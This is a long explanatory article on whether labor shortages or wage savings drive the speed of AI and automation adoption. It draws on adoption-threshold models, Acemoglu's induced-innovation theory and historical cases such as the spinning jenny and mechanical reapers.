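# Labor Scarcity and Cost Savings as Drivers of the Speed of AI Deployment

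## Labor shortage and wage savings as two reasons to automate

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people would otherwise do. Employers have two broad reasons to automate. The first is labor scarcity, which means that fewer workers are available at a given wage than before, or fewer than employers want. The second is cost savings, where employers can find enough workers but machines or software would do the same work for less money. The two reasons overlap because wages usually rise when workers are scarce.

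The mix of these two reasons matters for forecasting how artificial intelligence (AI) will spread. If employers used AI only for jobs they could not fill, it would spread first in aging countries and in occupations with long-standing vacancies, slow during recessions, when applicants return, and mostly do work that nobody was doing. If employers instead used AI wherever it cost less than a person, its spread would depend on wages and the price of AI. It would reach well-paid occupations early, even those with many applicants, and low-paid work late. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, describes this second pattern in low-wage settings, where firms hold back from automating because the gains do not cover the initial costs and the risks of using AI.

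Much of the literature does not distinguish between the two reasons. *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, assumes that firms economize on an input when its "price or scarcity" rises, and treats an aging population as raising both for labor.

### The adoption rule

There is a good reason for running them together, and it lies in how economists model the decision. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, give the rule in its simplest form. Let *W* be the wage, *A* the worker's output relative to a machine's, and *P* the cost of the machine. A firm automates a task when

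*W* / *A* > *P*.

The effective wage is what an employer pays for a given amount of work, rather than for an hour of someone's time. A picker who earns $20 an hour and picks 100 kilos an hour has an effective wage of $0.20 a kilo. A picker who earns the same but works twice as fast costs half as much per kilo, so high hourly pay alone does not make a machine worth buying. The adoption threshold is the point at which the effective wage exceeds the machine's cost for the same work.

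Scarcity is not a term in the rule, but it can push a firm over the threshold by raising *W*. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the effect of aging on factories this way. Younger and middle-aged people do most manual production work. As a population ages, there are fewer of them, their wages rise, and machines that were previously unprofitable become profitable. In their model, wages adjust until employers have exactly as many workers as they want, so no job stays empty and scarcity can lead to automation only by raising labor costs.

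A hypothetical example shows where the rule applies and where it doesn't. A fruit grower pays pickers $0.20 a kilo, and a picking machine would cost $0.22 a kilo, so the grower doesn't automate. Any of three changes could lead the grower to use the machine.

| What changes | Picker, per kilo | Machine, per kilo | Gain from the machine, per kilo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.20 | $0.22 | None |
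| (a) Pickers become scarce and their cost rises | $0.24 | $0.22 | $0.02 saved on picking |
| (b) The machine gets cheaper; pickers stay plentiful | $0.20 | $0.18 | $0.02 saved on picking |
| (c) Pay does not move, and the grower finds no pickers | $0.20, but nobody to hire | $0.22 | $0.28, because each unpicked kilo loses $0.50 |

In case (a), a labor shortage leads the grower to consider a machine, and a cost comparison settles the purchase. The grower could truthfully explain it with either "I couldn't get pickers" or "the machine was cheaper." In case (b), the grower buys the machine only to save money. Asking whether scarcity or savings drove the decision makes sense only if it means asking which changed beforehand, the supply of workers or the price of the machine.

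Case (c) is the only one in which a machine that costs more than a worker is worth using. The grower loses 50 cents on every kilo left on the tree, so a machine that picks a kilo for 22 cents is worth using, and so is one that does it for 49 cents. If AI spreads faster than its price would predict, this is the most likely way a labor shortage would be the cause. But the grower has no reason to replace any remaining pickers, who still cost 20 cents a kilo, so this kind of automation stops once the empty jobs are filled, until the machine gets cheaper or wages rise.

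### What counts as scarcity

Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013) point out in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* that "labor shortage" has no agreed definition. They use a fairly strict one, in which employers must want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions, and the gap must last. They concede that no precise line divides a shortage from a merely tight labor market.

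Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, had defined a shortage of American engineers and scientists in much the same way, as vacancies that firms cannot fill at the wage they currently pay. He showed that rising pay need not end such a shortage. If demand keeps growing, the wage that would balance the market rises as fast as the actual wage. Employers can therefore face both higher pay and unfilled vacancies for years, which puts them in cases (a) and (c) at once.

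Researchers use several measures of labor scarcity, which capture different things. Nguyen uses the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over as a percentage of those of working age. It reflects how many potential workers a country has, but not how many its employers want. Others count vacancies per job seeker in an occupation or region. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026), in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, use firm-level data, counting the vacancies that German companies failed to fill as planned in 2017. About 37 percent of the firms had some. The count includes posts that stayed empty, took longer than expected to fill or went to someone without the required skills. It therefore combines late hires with missing ones, which are rather different problems for a firm deciding whether to buy a machine.

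Automation is also only one of many ways an employer can respond to a labor shortage. Barnow and colleagues list overtime, wider advertising, lower entry requirements, training, better pay, contracting out and turning down work, and they note that replacing labor with equipment may take several years. Sometimes the shortage ends before then. American employers struggled to find pharmacists when grocery stores were opening pharmacy counters and existing pharmacies were extending their hours. As pay rose and posts became harder to fill, employers wanted fewer pharmacists.

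### Why wages may not rise

The grower with fruit rotting on the trees could offer more than 20 cents. If that brought in pickers, case (c) would turn into case (a) or disappear. So how much unfilled vacancies matter as a separate driver depends on how readily employers raise pay in response to them.

Pay in Germany has responded weakly to labor scarcity. The number of vacancies per job seeker tripled between 2010 and 2022. Börschlein, Bossler and Popp (2024), in *Scarce Workers, High Wages?*, estimate that multiplying this ratio by about 2.7 raises full-time pay by 0.4 to 1.1 percent. On those figures, scarcity explains only 7 to 19 percent of German real wage growth from 2012 to 2022. Their method compares occupations and regions within the same years, so it would miss a pay rise common to all of them, but the response is small even with some allowance for that.

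One old explanation is pay equity with existing staff. A firm that offers new hires more may have to raise pay for everyone already doing the job. In the orchard, suppose the grower has pickers for 90,000 kilos, needs more for the last 10,000, and could attract them at $0.21 a kilo. The new pickers would cost $2,100 and the one-cent raise for everyone else another $900, which comes to $0.30 for each extra kilo. At $0.22, the machine is cheaper for that fruit, even though every picker is paid less than that per kilo. The adoption rule still holds, but only if "wage" means the full cost of one more worker, which no pay statistic records.

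How often this happens is less clear. Friedrich and Zator (2024), in *Price Discovery in Labor Markets*, looked for it in German company data and found mixed support. Friedrich and Zator (2026), in a later version of *Price Discovery in Labor Markets*, report only weak evidence. They put more weight on firms not knowing the going rate. Companies that complain of being unable to find workers tend to underpay at first and raise pay later, and the higher wages ease their difficulties. The 2024 version finds that a firm has trouble hiring after pay rises in other local industries, and that the adjustment takes about two years. Friedrich told Kellogg Insight, in *When You're Stuck on "Help Wanted"* (2026), that small shops are slowest to notice, and that firms start low for fear of overpaying. If this is the usual cause, many shortages will end before a firm can install a machine that takes several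 years to put in place. Software that a firm can start using within weeks is more likely to be in use while the job is still unfilled.

In some occupations the employer has little say over pay. Barnow and colleagues give the example of American home care, where government rules on reimbursement for Medicare and Medicaid patients have often made recruitment difficult. British social care has the same problem on a larger scale. A high vacancy rate would normally push up wages and perhaps prices, but the Migration Advisory Committee's *Adult social care and immigration* (2022) found that the structure of public funding, and the shortfall in it, left limited room for that. Local councils buy most of the care on constrained budgets, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Fair pay agreement consultation impact assessment* (2025) describes providers holding down pay to compete for this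 work at the lowest possible price. The Homecare Association (2026) reports that vacancies in the sector have since fallen from a peak of 10.7 percent in 2021/22 to 7 percent. The Department of Health and Social Care attributes recent growth in staff to recruitment from abroad, so neither market wages nor automation accounts for most of the fall. Tight budgets also make it harder to automate, since a provider that cannot afford to raise pay may not be able to afford machines.

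Employers may also hold pay down because they have power over wages, which economists call monopsony. The NBER's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* traces this power to having few employers in an area, the effort of searching for another job, and differences between jobs that make workers reluctant to switch. Like the orchard, an employer with this power has to raise everyone's pay to hire one more person, so it stops hiring early, and this feels to the employer like a labor shortage. Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* suggests that some of the perceived "skills gap" may be employers not finding skilled people at a wage they are willing to pay.

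### Four meanings of pace

The pace of automation can refer to at least four speeds: how soon someone invents a machine, when a given firm first adopts it, how fast it spreads to other firms, and how intensively each firm uses it. A driver can speed up one of these without affecting the others.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use patents and exports to study the development of automation technology, and installed robots to study its adoption. Most comparable work covers only adoption, including a study of American farms that lost their Mexican seasonal workers, the braceros. The distinction matters because technology invented in one country can be adopted in another. Economists call it induced innovation when inventors focus on saving whatever input has become scarce or expensive, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find that aging countries develop more automation technology and export it to the rest of the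 world. A shortage of factory workers in Japan can thus lead to a machine that a firm elsewhere, with plenty of applicants, buys because it is cheap. A survey of that firm would record a cost-saving motive but not the labor shortage that led to the machine.

First adoption is the easiest of the four to count. Nguyen found that 1,656 of 89,380 firms in 144 countries described adopting AI, automation or robotics in their production between 2022 and 2025 or shortly before. Repeated counts can measure diffusion, the spread among firms. Carioli and colleagues cite official European figures in which the share of firms using AI rose from 7 percent in 2021 to 13 percent in 2024.

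Many firms that adopt AI use it narrowly. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by Carioli and colleagues, 88 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, but only about a third had extended it across the company. Carioli and colleagues' own German data cover both whether a firm uses AI and how broadly, meaning how many of five kinds of AI it uses and in how many of five areas. Adopters averaged about 1.8 kinds and 1.8 areas. Labor shortage and wage savings could plausibly differ most in how they affect this breadth. A company that buys AI to cover one empty post may never use it for anything else, while a company that finds AI cheaper than staff has a reason to extend it to every similar job.

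### Telling cause from coincidence

Firms with many vacancies may well use more technology, but that alone is weak evidence that labor shortages lead firms to automate. Fast-growing companies have more jobs to fill and more money for equipment. New technology can also remove vacancies, or create them because somebody has to run it.

A natural experiment avoids this problem by using an outside event that changes conditions for some people or places but not others. A recent example, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), examines how GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, affected hiring at 5,414 multinational firms. Early adopters were larger and more technical than other firms and had been hiring more before the launch, so Raymond and Dillon used the firms' software procurement cycles, whose timing was fixed in advance. Where a scheduled review prompted adoption,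 quarterly technical hiring was 29 percent lower after a year. This is an effect of AI on hiring, the reverse of the question about scarcity, and it means that hiring figures collected after a firm adopts AI are partly a result of the adoption.

A similar approach uses an instrumental variable, an outside factor that shifts the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Carioli and colleagues use the number of people working for bankrupt firms in the same German district. When local firms fail, more people look for work and the surviving firms fill their vacancies more easily. If the survivors then adopt less AI, easier hiring is a plausible reason, because other firms' bankruptcies should not otherwise affect that choice. This assumption could fail, since bankruptcies may cluster in a local slump that also discourages investment in AI. The method would then overstate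 the importance of scarcity.

Studies of aging use older population data because people deciding how many children to have decades ago were not responding to today's software. Acemoglu and Restrepo predict the age of today's workforce from past birth rates, because the current age mix partly reflects migrants who moved toward or away from changing industries. Nguyen projects each country's population forward from its age structure in 2000, using worldwide average survival rates.

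Such instruments can isolate the effect of having fewer workers, but they cannot by themselves show whether a small generation led to higher wages, unfilled jobs or both. Any of these would appear in the results as an effect of aging on automation. Researchers also need data on wages and vacancies to distinguish a grower who must pay pickers more from one who cannot find any.

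## Economic theory of when scarce labor speeds up automation

The adoption rule applies once a machine is on sale. Developers decide whether to create the machine, and how far to develop it, based on what they expect to earn from it. Economists have argued for two centuries about whether a shortage of workers raises or lowers those earnings.

In *The Theory of Wages* (Hicks, 1932), John Hicks tried to explain why most inventions seemed to save labor. His explanation was induced innovation, the idea that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention". Capital had grown faster than the labor force in Europe for centuries, which made labor the expensive input. He called inventions with any other cause autonomous and saw no reason why they should lean toward saving labor. He also considered whether labor-saving inventions merely attracted more notice because they caused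 more conflict, or whether the physics of the age happened to favor machinery, but he thought neither explanation was enough.

Some induced inventions are profitable only because labor now costs more, while others would have been profitable at the old prices too, if anyone had known about them. If the cost of hand-picking fruit rises from $0.20 to $0.24 a kilo, for example, an engineer might respond by inventing a picking machine. A machine that picks for $0.22 a kilo would save money only for growers who face the shortage, but one that picks for $0.18 would save money even for growers who can still hire pickers at $0.20. Hicks thought inventions of this second kind were uncommon, and that they were the only ones likely to reduce real wages. He expected them mainly in industries that had kept their old methods while capital accumulated elsewhere.

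Scarce labor can also slow technology down by shrinking its market. Technology that people work with has fewer users when there are fewer workers, and high wages reduce the profits of the firms that might buy it. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, points out that scarcity slows technology down in the most widely used models of economic growth. In some, new technology comes built into equipment, and a smaller workforce needs less equipment. In others, lower employment discourages new firms from entering with new products. These models do not fit the historian H. J. Habakkuk's claim that scarce labor sped up American mechanization, or Robert Allen's similar account of the Industrial Revolution in Britain.

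### Acemoglu's condition

Acemoglu showed that either prediction can be right, depending on how technology affects the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more worker. Strongly labor-saving technology lowers it, while strongly labor-complementary technology raises it.

Let *L* be the number of workers, *T* the level of technology, *G*(*L*, *T*) the output they produce together and *C*(*T*) the cost of developing the technology. Other inputs, such as land, stay the same. In the main version of the model, a single inventor sells the technology to many competing firms and chooses the *T* that maximizes

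*G*(*L*, *T*) − *C*(*T*).

The inventor keeps improving the technology until the next improvement would cost as much as it adds to output. If some workers then leave, the next improvement costs the same as before but may add more or less to output. If better technology makes an extra worker less valuable, an extra worker also makes better technology less valuable, because the same cross-derivative, ∂²*G*/∂*L*∂*T*, measures both effects. Losing a worker then makes better technology more valuable. Scarcity therefore raises *T* when technology is strongly labor-saving (the cross-derivative is negative) and lowers it when technology is strongly labor-complementary (the cross-derivative is positive).

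The theorem assumes that development costs rise at an increasing rate. If technology has several components, it also assumes that progress in one does not make progress in another less worthwhile. It does not cover cases where some components save labor and others complement it.

Hicks considered almost the same definition of "labor-saving" but rejected it because he suspected that most inventions raise the marginal products of both labor and capital, which would leave too many of them unclassified. If he was right, scarcity discourages more inventions than it encourages. Acemoglu concedes that the long rise in wages also suggests this, since technology that kept lowering the value of an extra worker would seem to push pay down. But he shows that wages can rise despite such technology if each round of machines also adds to the knowledge that later firms build on. The machines then lower wages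 at first, and wages grow faster afterward.

### Two cases in numbers

In the first case, output is 10√(*L* + *T*), so one unit of technology does the same work as one worker. Technology costs *T*²/8, and the inventor adds it until the extra output, 5/√(*L* + *T*), equals the extra cost, *T*/4. In the second case, output is *T*√*L*, so technology multiplies what the workers produce. Technology costs *T*²/4, and the inventor adds it until the extra output, √*L*, equals the extra cost, *T*/2. In both cases, the number of workers falls from 9 to 4, and the wage equals the marginal product of labor.

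| | Technology replaces workers | Technology multiplies their output |
|---|---|---|
| Technology chosen with 9 workers | 5.3 | 6 |
| Technology chosen with 4 workers | 6.25 | 4 |
| Wage with 9 workers | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Wage with 4 workers, before technology adjusts | 1.64 | 1.50 |
| Wage with 4 workers, after technology adjusts | 1.56 | 1.00 |

A labor shortage speeds up the adoption of technology that replaces workers and slows the adoption of technology that complements them. Even the speedup is modest. When five people leave, the extra technology does the work of about one.

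Wages can be a misleading measure of labor scarcity. When technology replaces workers, pay ends up 18 percent higher, so the scarcity is easy to see. If technology instead multiplies workers' output, pay rises by half and then falls back to its starting level, because the remaining workers have poorer tools. In that second case, a researcher who measured scarcity by wages would find none, even though more than half the workforce had gone.

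In this theory, higher wages and fewer workers usually have the same effect on technology. In one of Acemoglu's examples, raising the wage from a market level of 4 to a legal minimum of 5 cuts employment by about half and raises the level of technology from 0.75 to 0.80, just as losing those workers would. But he also gives an example in which automation responds so strongly that wages fall when labor becomes scarcer. In such an economy, evidence from minimum wages would be a poor guide to the effects of labor shortages.

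In this model, as in the model of aging, wages adjust until every job is filled. The theorem therefore applies to a grower who has to pay pickers more, but not to one who cannot find any.

### Faster automation without higher output

In a fully competitive economy, firms choose their own technology and bear its full cost and benefit. A labor shortage that gives them a small push to become more productive therefore brings no net gain, although people sometimes welcome shortages for this reason.

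The case in which technology replaces workers shows why. With 9 workers, firms choose a level of 5.3. Going up to 6.25 would raise output by about 1.25 and costs by about 1.38, leaving firms worse off. A very small increase from 5.3 would raise output and costs by almost exactly the same amount, because firms have already raised the level as far as is profitable. Losing five workers makes the higher level worthwhile, but firms had not been missing an opportunity before then. Acemoglu applies the point to Habakkuk's comparison. If markets were fully competitive, American machines would have reduced Britain's net output, since otherwise the British would have bought them too.

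A shortage can raise net output through technology only if firms were previously investing too little in it. They may do so because they can learn from each other's technology without paying for it, or because inventors cannot collect everything their inventions are worth to users. If the step from 5.3 to 6.25 also gave other firms a free benefit of 1.25, it would be worth taking even with 9 workers, yet no single firm would take it. A shortage would then push firms toward investment that was already worthwhile. Total output may still fall, because fewer people are working.

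This qualification matters much more for whether shortages make a country richer than for the pace of automation. The level of technology rises from 5.3 to 6.25 whether or not there is a net gain.

### Machines that take over tasks

Technology is not strongly labor-saving in most of the formulas that economists use for output, and it never is in the most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function. It is most likely to be strongly labor-saving in models where machines take over whole tasks.

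The economist Joseph Zeira built two of them. In Zeira (2006), *Machines as Engines of Growth*, a producer can make a good with *l* workers and tools worth *k*, or with a machine worth *m*. If *w* is the wage and *R* the cost of using a unit of capital, the machine pays when

(*m* − *k*) / *l* ≤ *w* / *R*.

Suppose a $110,000 machine replaces one worker who uses $10,000 of tools, and capital costs 20 percent a year in interest and wear. The extra $100,000 of capital costs $20,000 a year, so a factory that pays a wage of $30,000 a year buys the machine and a factory that pays $10,000 doesn't, even if both know about it. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, concluded that only highly productive countries adopt such inventions, which widens their lead over the rest.

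The task model that Acemoglu and Restrepo use to study aging adds a limit on what machines can do. Production in each industry consists of many tasks, only some of which engineers have found ways to automate. For those tasks, the adoption rule determines whether a firm rents the machine. A shortage of production workers pushes more industries past the threshold for adopting existing machines, and it also makes new machines more profitable to develop. Both effects are larger in industries that depend heavily on the scarce workers, and the effect on development is also larger where tasks are easier to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo look for this pattern in data on industrial robots.

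In their model, costlier labor always means more automation, because they assume that the technology replaces people. That assumption removes the ambiguity in Acemoglu's earlier result. When Acemoglu tested a version of Zeira's model against his own condition, he found that the model had a strong tendency to meet it but did not always do so. When an inventor sells the machines, whether the condition holds can depend on how steeply development costs rise and on labor's share of income. It always holds in a variant where production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land.

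Real economies contain both kinds of technology. Acemoglu shows that when labor becomes scarce and wages rise everywhere, technological progress can speed up in some industries and slow down in others. This complicates any study that compares industries, because part of the gap it finds may come from a slowdown in the comparison group.

### AI that replaces and AI that assists

*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) illustrates the distinction with two farm inventions. A tomato harvester saves labor because it brings in the same crop with fewer people. A new fertilizer adds to what labor produces because the same people get a bigger crop from the same land. San found that patents for harvesting machinery rose most in the crops that lost the most Mexican workers, as the theory predicts for labor-saving inventions.

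By the same reasoning, AI that answers customers' calls on its own should spread faster where call-center staff are scarce. AI that helps staff answer calls better may not, because a firm with fewer staff has fewer people to use it.

Labor scarcity can also encourage the adoption of AI that assists workers, not only AI that replaces them. Acemoglu shows that technology that makes each worker more productive can be strongly labor-saving if other inputs limit how much the extra effort can achieve. For example, a clinic's scanners might produce 100 images a day, and each doctor might read 20 of them, or 25 with an AI assistant. Five doctors can already read every image, so the assistant adds nothing. With four doctors it adds 20 readings a day, so the shortage gives the clinic a reason to buy it. If the clinic instead had an endless backlog, the assistant would add 25 readings with five doctors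 but only 20 with four, so the shortage would make it less valuable.

How scarcity affects the adoption of an AI assistant depends on whether there is more work for the assisted workers to do. Raymond and Dillon's finding that technical hiring fell after firms adopted GitHub Copilot suggests that an assistant can reduce the need for extra staff, at least in its first year. But the finding doesn't measure what one more programmer would have produced.

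### Whether automation slows itself down

If scarce labor encourages automation, plentiful labor should discourage it. San concludes from this that an advance in AI frees workers or lowers their wages, and that cheaper labor then weakens the incentive to develop more AI. This would limit both the long-run growth of AI and the unemployment it causes.

The argument depends on automation lowering wages, which may not happen. In Zeira's 2006 model, machines make some goods more plentiful, which raises the value of the work that people still do. Wages rise as a result, and this encourages more automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for either outcome. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces lowers their wages, because it takes their tasks and adds little to productivity. A machine that saves a great deal can raise wages by increasing demand for workers in the remaining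 tasks. As AI gets cheaper, its savings grow, so San's feedback could weaken or reverse.

San's argument is only about the wage side of the adoption rule. A fall in wages could stop automation for good if the price of AI stayed constant, but it only postpones automation if that price keeps falling. Suppose AI and a worker cost the same for a task, and wages then change by 20 percent while AI's price falls at a steady rate.

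| Yearly fall in AI's price | Delay if wages fall 20% | Time gained if wages rise 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 20% | 1 year | 10 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 3 months |

The right-hand column applies to labor shortages. A shortage that raises pay by a fifth brings automation forward by years when machine prices fall slowly, but by only a few months when they halve every year. If software prices fall faster than robot prices, wages should have less effect on when firms adopt software than on when they adopt robots. The relevant price is the full cost of doing the task, including setup and human checking, which can fall much more slowly than the price of the AI model.

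The feedback also affects only what Hicks called induced inventions. If AI gets cheaper because chips improve, or because developers are pursuing customers in other countries, low wages in one place will do little to stop the price from falling.

In formal models, San's conclusion also holds only under certain conditions. In Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), *The Race between Man and Machine*, automation makes labor cheaper to use, which discourages further automation and encourages firms to create new tasks for people. The economy can then settle on a path where automation and new tasks advance together. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate every task. *The Race between man and machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), a plain-language brief on the same work, cautions that the balancing force is not guaranteed to be strong enough.

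Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. In this model, wages still adjust to automation but do not prevent it. They end up equal to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. Some less essential jobs may remain for people, but the economy automates all the work that growth depends on, and labor's share of total income approaches zero.

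Falling wages can also fail to protect jobs because workers are customers. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model local service firms, such as law and design offices, that either keep a team working with AI or let AI take over much of the team's work. The team earns a higher margin on each sale, but its salaries are fixed, while AI fees rise and fall with orders. Suppose the team earns an extra 20 cents per dollar of sales and costs an extra $150,000 a year. At $800,000 in sales, it brings in an extra $160,000 and is worth keeping. If other local firms automate, wages might fall by 10 percent, reducing the team's extra cost to $135,000. But if the lost paychecks also cut the firm's sales to $640,000, the team brings in only an extra $128,000, and the firm automates too.

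The price of AI does not affect that choice, because rivals selling a cheaper AI-only service pay the same price for AI, and that price determines what the firm can charge. Banerjee and Wang find that more flexible wages make such a spiral less likely but do not rule it out. Their result is theoretical, and it depends on displaced workers not quickly replacing their lost earnings locally and on AI fees leaving the region.

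## Historical accounts of mechanization in high-wage economies

Economic theory predicts that scarce labor speeds up technology that replaces workers. Economic historians have looked for this effect in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when machines took over spinning, harvesting and much else. Their cases span decades, long enough to follow a machine from its invention to the last places to adopt it. But most compare countries or periods, and high-wage places also tend to differ from low-wage ones in resources, skills, interest rates and markets.

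### American factories and abundant land

The best-known account is H. J. Habakkuk's *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962), which argued that American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones because labor was scarcer. Land was plentiful, so people could make a good living by farming, and factories had to match that to hire them. In a passage that Acemoglu quotes, Habakkuk attributed Americans' stronger incentive to mechanize to "the dearness and inelasticity of American, compared with British, labour".

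Habakkuk used "dear labor" to mean labor with a high effective wage. Inelastic labor is a separate problem, in which a slightly better offer attracts few extra workers. A growing firm facing it, like the fruit grower who can't find the last few pickers, might buy a machine just for the additional work.

Much of the evidence came from a few British engineers who toured American factories in the 1850s and admired the machinery. Temin (1966), in *Labor Scarcity and the Problem of American Industrial Efficiency in the 1850's*, questioned how much their reports could prove. Temin later said, in reply to a critic, that the reports were too vague to show even whether Britain and the United States used different technology.

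Expensive capital also weakens the incentive to mechanize. Suppose a $1,000 machine loses a tenth of its value each year. It costs $150 a year where interest is 5 percent and $200 where interest is 10 percent, so wages in the second country must be a third higher to make the machine equally attractive. James and Skinner (1984), in *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*, cite evidence that interest rates were higher in America than in Britain and that American manufacturing had less capital in total, which is hard to reconcile with a general rush to mechanize. They also point out that only a few industries most impressed the British engineers, and that these relied on skilled workers. Habakkuk's claim may hold for those industries but not for American manufacturing as a whole.

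Abundant land also made materials cheap. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg noted that American woodworking machines were fast but wasted a lot of timber. Even a British workshop paying American wages might have rejected such a machine because wood cost more in Britain. We therefore can't separate the effect of wages on mechanization from that of wood prices by comparing just the two countries.

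### The spinning jenny in England and France

Robert Allen calculated whether the spinning jenny was profitable to buy. James Hargreaves developed the machine in Lancashire in the mid-1760s, and it let one woman work many spindles at once. A spinning wheel cost about a shilling, and a jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings.

Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, treats the spinning jenny as an investment by a woman who spins at home. In his central case, she spins for 40 percent of a full day on 250 days a year, the equivalent of 100 full days. The jenny triples what she spins in an hour, so it saves her about 67 of those full days. Allen values the saved time at her daily wage, subtracts a tenth of the jenny's price each year for repairs, and assumes the machine lasts ten years.

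| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Daily wage of a spinner | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price of a jenny in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Yearly saving after repairs | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Yearly return on the purchase | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments returned about 15 percent, so the spinning jenny was a good investment in England but a poor one in France. Allen's estimate for India, a return of −5.2 percent, is conjecture because he had to guess what a jenny would have cost there.

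The number of jennies in use fits these returns. Britain reportedly had 20,070 by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-supported factories. French spinners could have known about the jenny, since a government inspector had obtained one from Lancashire in 1771 and officials promoted copies of it. Allen concludes that the same returns explain where the jenny was invented. He estimates that it cost no more than £500 to develop, but even that was worth spending only where people would use the machine.

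Allen's account of mechanized spinning is mainly about cost savings. He argues that England mechanized because its labor was expensive compared with its machines, and he traces the high wages to a trade boom that came with the empire. England had no obvious shortage of spinners, with more than a million women and children doing the work by 1750.

Allen had assumed that a spinner with a jenny would spin the same amount of yarn in less time. An early objection came from Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*. They assumed instead that she would work the same hours and sell more yarn, and calculated that the jenny would then have been profitable in France too. Allen accepted that this was more realistic. But more yarn also requires more carding and reeling, the steps before and after spinning, and when he included them he again found a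 profit only in England. Gragnolati and colleagues also stress market size, because a jenny paid for itself only if sales grew enough to cover its price, and for some time only English sales did. On that view, high wages were part of the explanation but would not have been enough in a country with few customers for cotton.

### How much spinners earned

Allen later argued that spinners' pay rose just as the major spinning inventions appeared. In his figures, a spinner's daily pay went from 6 pence in 1700 to 8 pence in 1750 and 12 pence in the early 1770s. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, checked this against the account books of cloth merchants, workhouses and charities, and found that most spinners earned 3 to 4 pence a day. Only the very best spinners in these records managed four pounds of yarn a week, whereas historians had assumed that a woman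 could spin a pound a day. Pay rose by about 0.3 percent a year over more than two centuries, with no surge before the spinning jenny.

Humphries and Schneider suggest several reasons why growing demand for yarn did not raise pay. Merchants could recruit in more distant villages. One sailcloth maker in Warrington employed about 8,000 spinners in and around the town in 1756. Merchants could also import yarn from Ireland or get it from workhouses. In Suffolk, the yarn makers met once a year to fix what they would all pay.

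Employers complained about labor scarcity. In 1760 the cloth merchant George Wansey wrote, "Our workfolk are grown scarce, saucy and bad," and predicted that he would make £100 less than the year before, but his papers show that he made £109 more.

Allen (2018) replied in *Spinning their Wheels* that spinners earned little because they worked short hours. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 percent of full time, which gives 3.2 pence a day, close to what Humphries and Schneider found for the years after 1730. He also objected that many of their records came from charities and spinning schools, where workers were likely to be slow. He added that if women's labor was so cheap, there was less reason to buy a jenny, since the machine saved that labor.

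In *Wages at the Wheel*, Humphries and Schneider (2019) responded with 1,726 more observations. They doubted that poor women would turn down available work. Merchants paid by the pound in any case, so the hours a woman worked did not affect their costs. Humphries and Schneider also noticed that Allen had dropped the 12-pence figure from his series, which left pay flat from 1750 to 1779.

The dispute over hours has limited bearing on Allen's calculation for England, because the value of the time saved in his original formula depends on a woman's yearly earnings, regardless of her hours or rate of pay. If she made 3.5 pence for a full day's work on 250 days a year, the formula gives a return of about 59 percent, higher than for Allen's better-paid part-timer. So the poverty of English spinners does not by itself refute his calculation.

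It matters more for France, where a woman who earned 9 sous and spun all day would have made a return of about 42 percent on a jenny. Low wages would then no longer explain why she went without one. French account books might settle this, but Allen's French wages rest on the same kind of travelers' reports that Humphries and Schneider distrust for England. Their case is stronger on timing. If pay was flat, it cannot explain why Hargreaves and his rivals built their machines in the 1760s and 1770s rather than a generation earlier.

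*Fighting for Growth*, a study of military recruitment in industrializing England, reports that employers adopted more labor-saving machines where the armed forces recruited heavily. Its instrumental variable is how easily warships could reach different parts of the coast, which affected how many men the navy took. Places that warships could reach easily may also have been good for trade, which could have brought in machines regardless of recruitment. But trade would probably have brought in other new technology as well, and naval recruitment had only a weak connection with technology that did not save labor. The study is better evidence for the role of scarcity than the spinning debate offers, because it measures the loss of workers directly instead of relying on high wages, which could have several causes.

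### Reapers and the size of farms

A machine can be too expensive for one buyer and a good purchase for another who pays the same wages, if the second has more work for it. Mechanical reapers, which horses pulled through the grain, were on sale in the United States by the 1840s, yet few Midwestern farmers bought one before the mid-1850s. In 1966 the economic historian Paul David explained the delay by calculating how much grain a farm needed before a reaper paid:

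acres needed = yearly cost of the reaper in days' wages / days of labor saved per acre.

Around 1850 a reaper cost the equivalent of 98 days' harvest wages. David estimated annual wear and interest at 13 percent of the price, or 12.7 days' wages. The machine saved a little over a quarter of a day's work per acre, so a farmer needed about 46 acres of grain to break even, more than most farms in the region grew. By the mid-1850s wages had risen relative to the price of reapers, so a reaper cost 74 days' wages. The threshold fell to 35 acres, and sales rose sharply.

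Alan Olmstead showed in 1975 that many farmers shared reapers, whereas David had assumed that each farmer would buy one alone. Neighbors bought machines together, and owners cut other people's grain for a fee. Two farms with 25 acres each could together pass the 1850 threshold of 46 acres, and one reaper could cut far more than that in a harvest, so farmers who shared did not need to wait for wages to rise. Olmstead gave more weight to improvements in the reapers.

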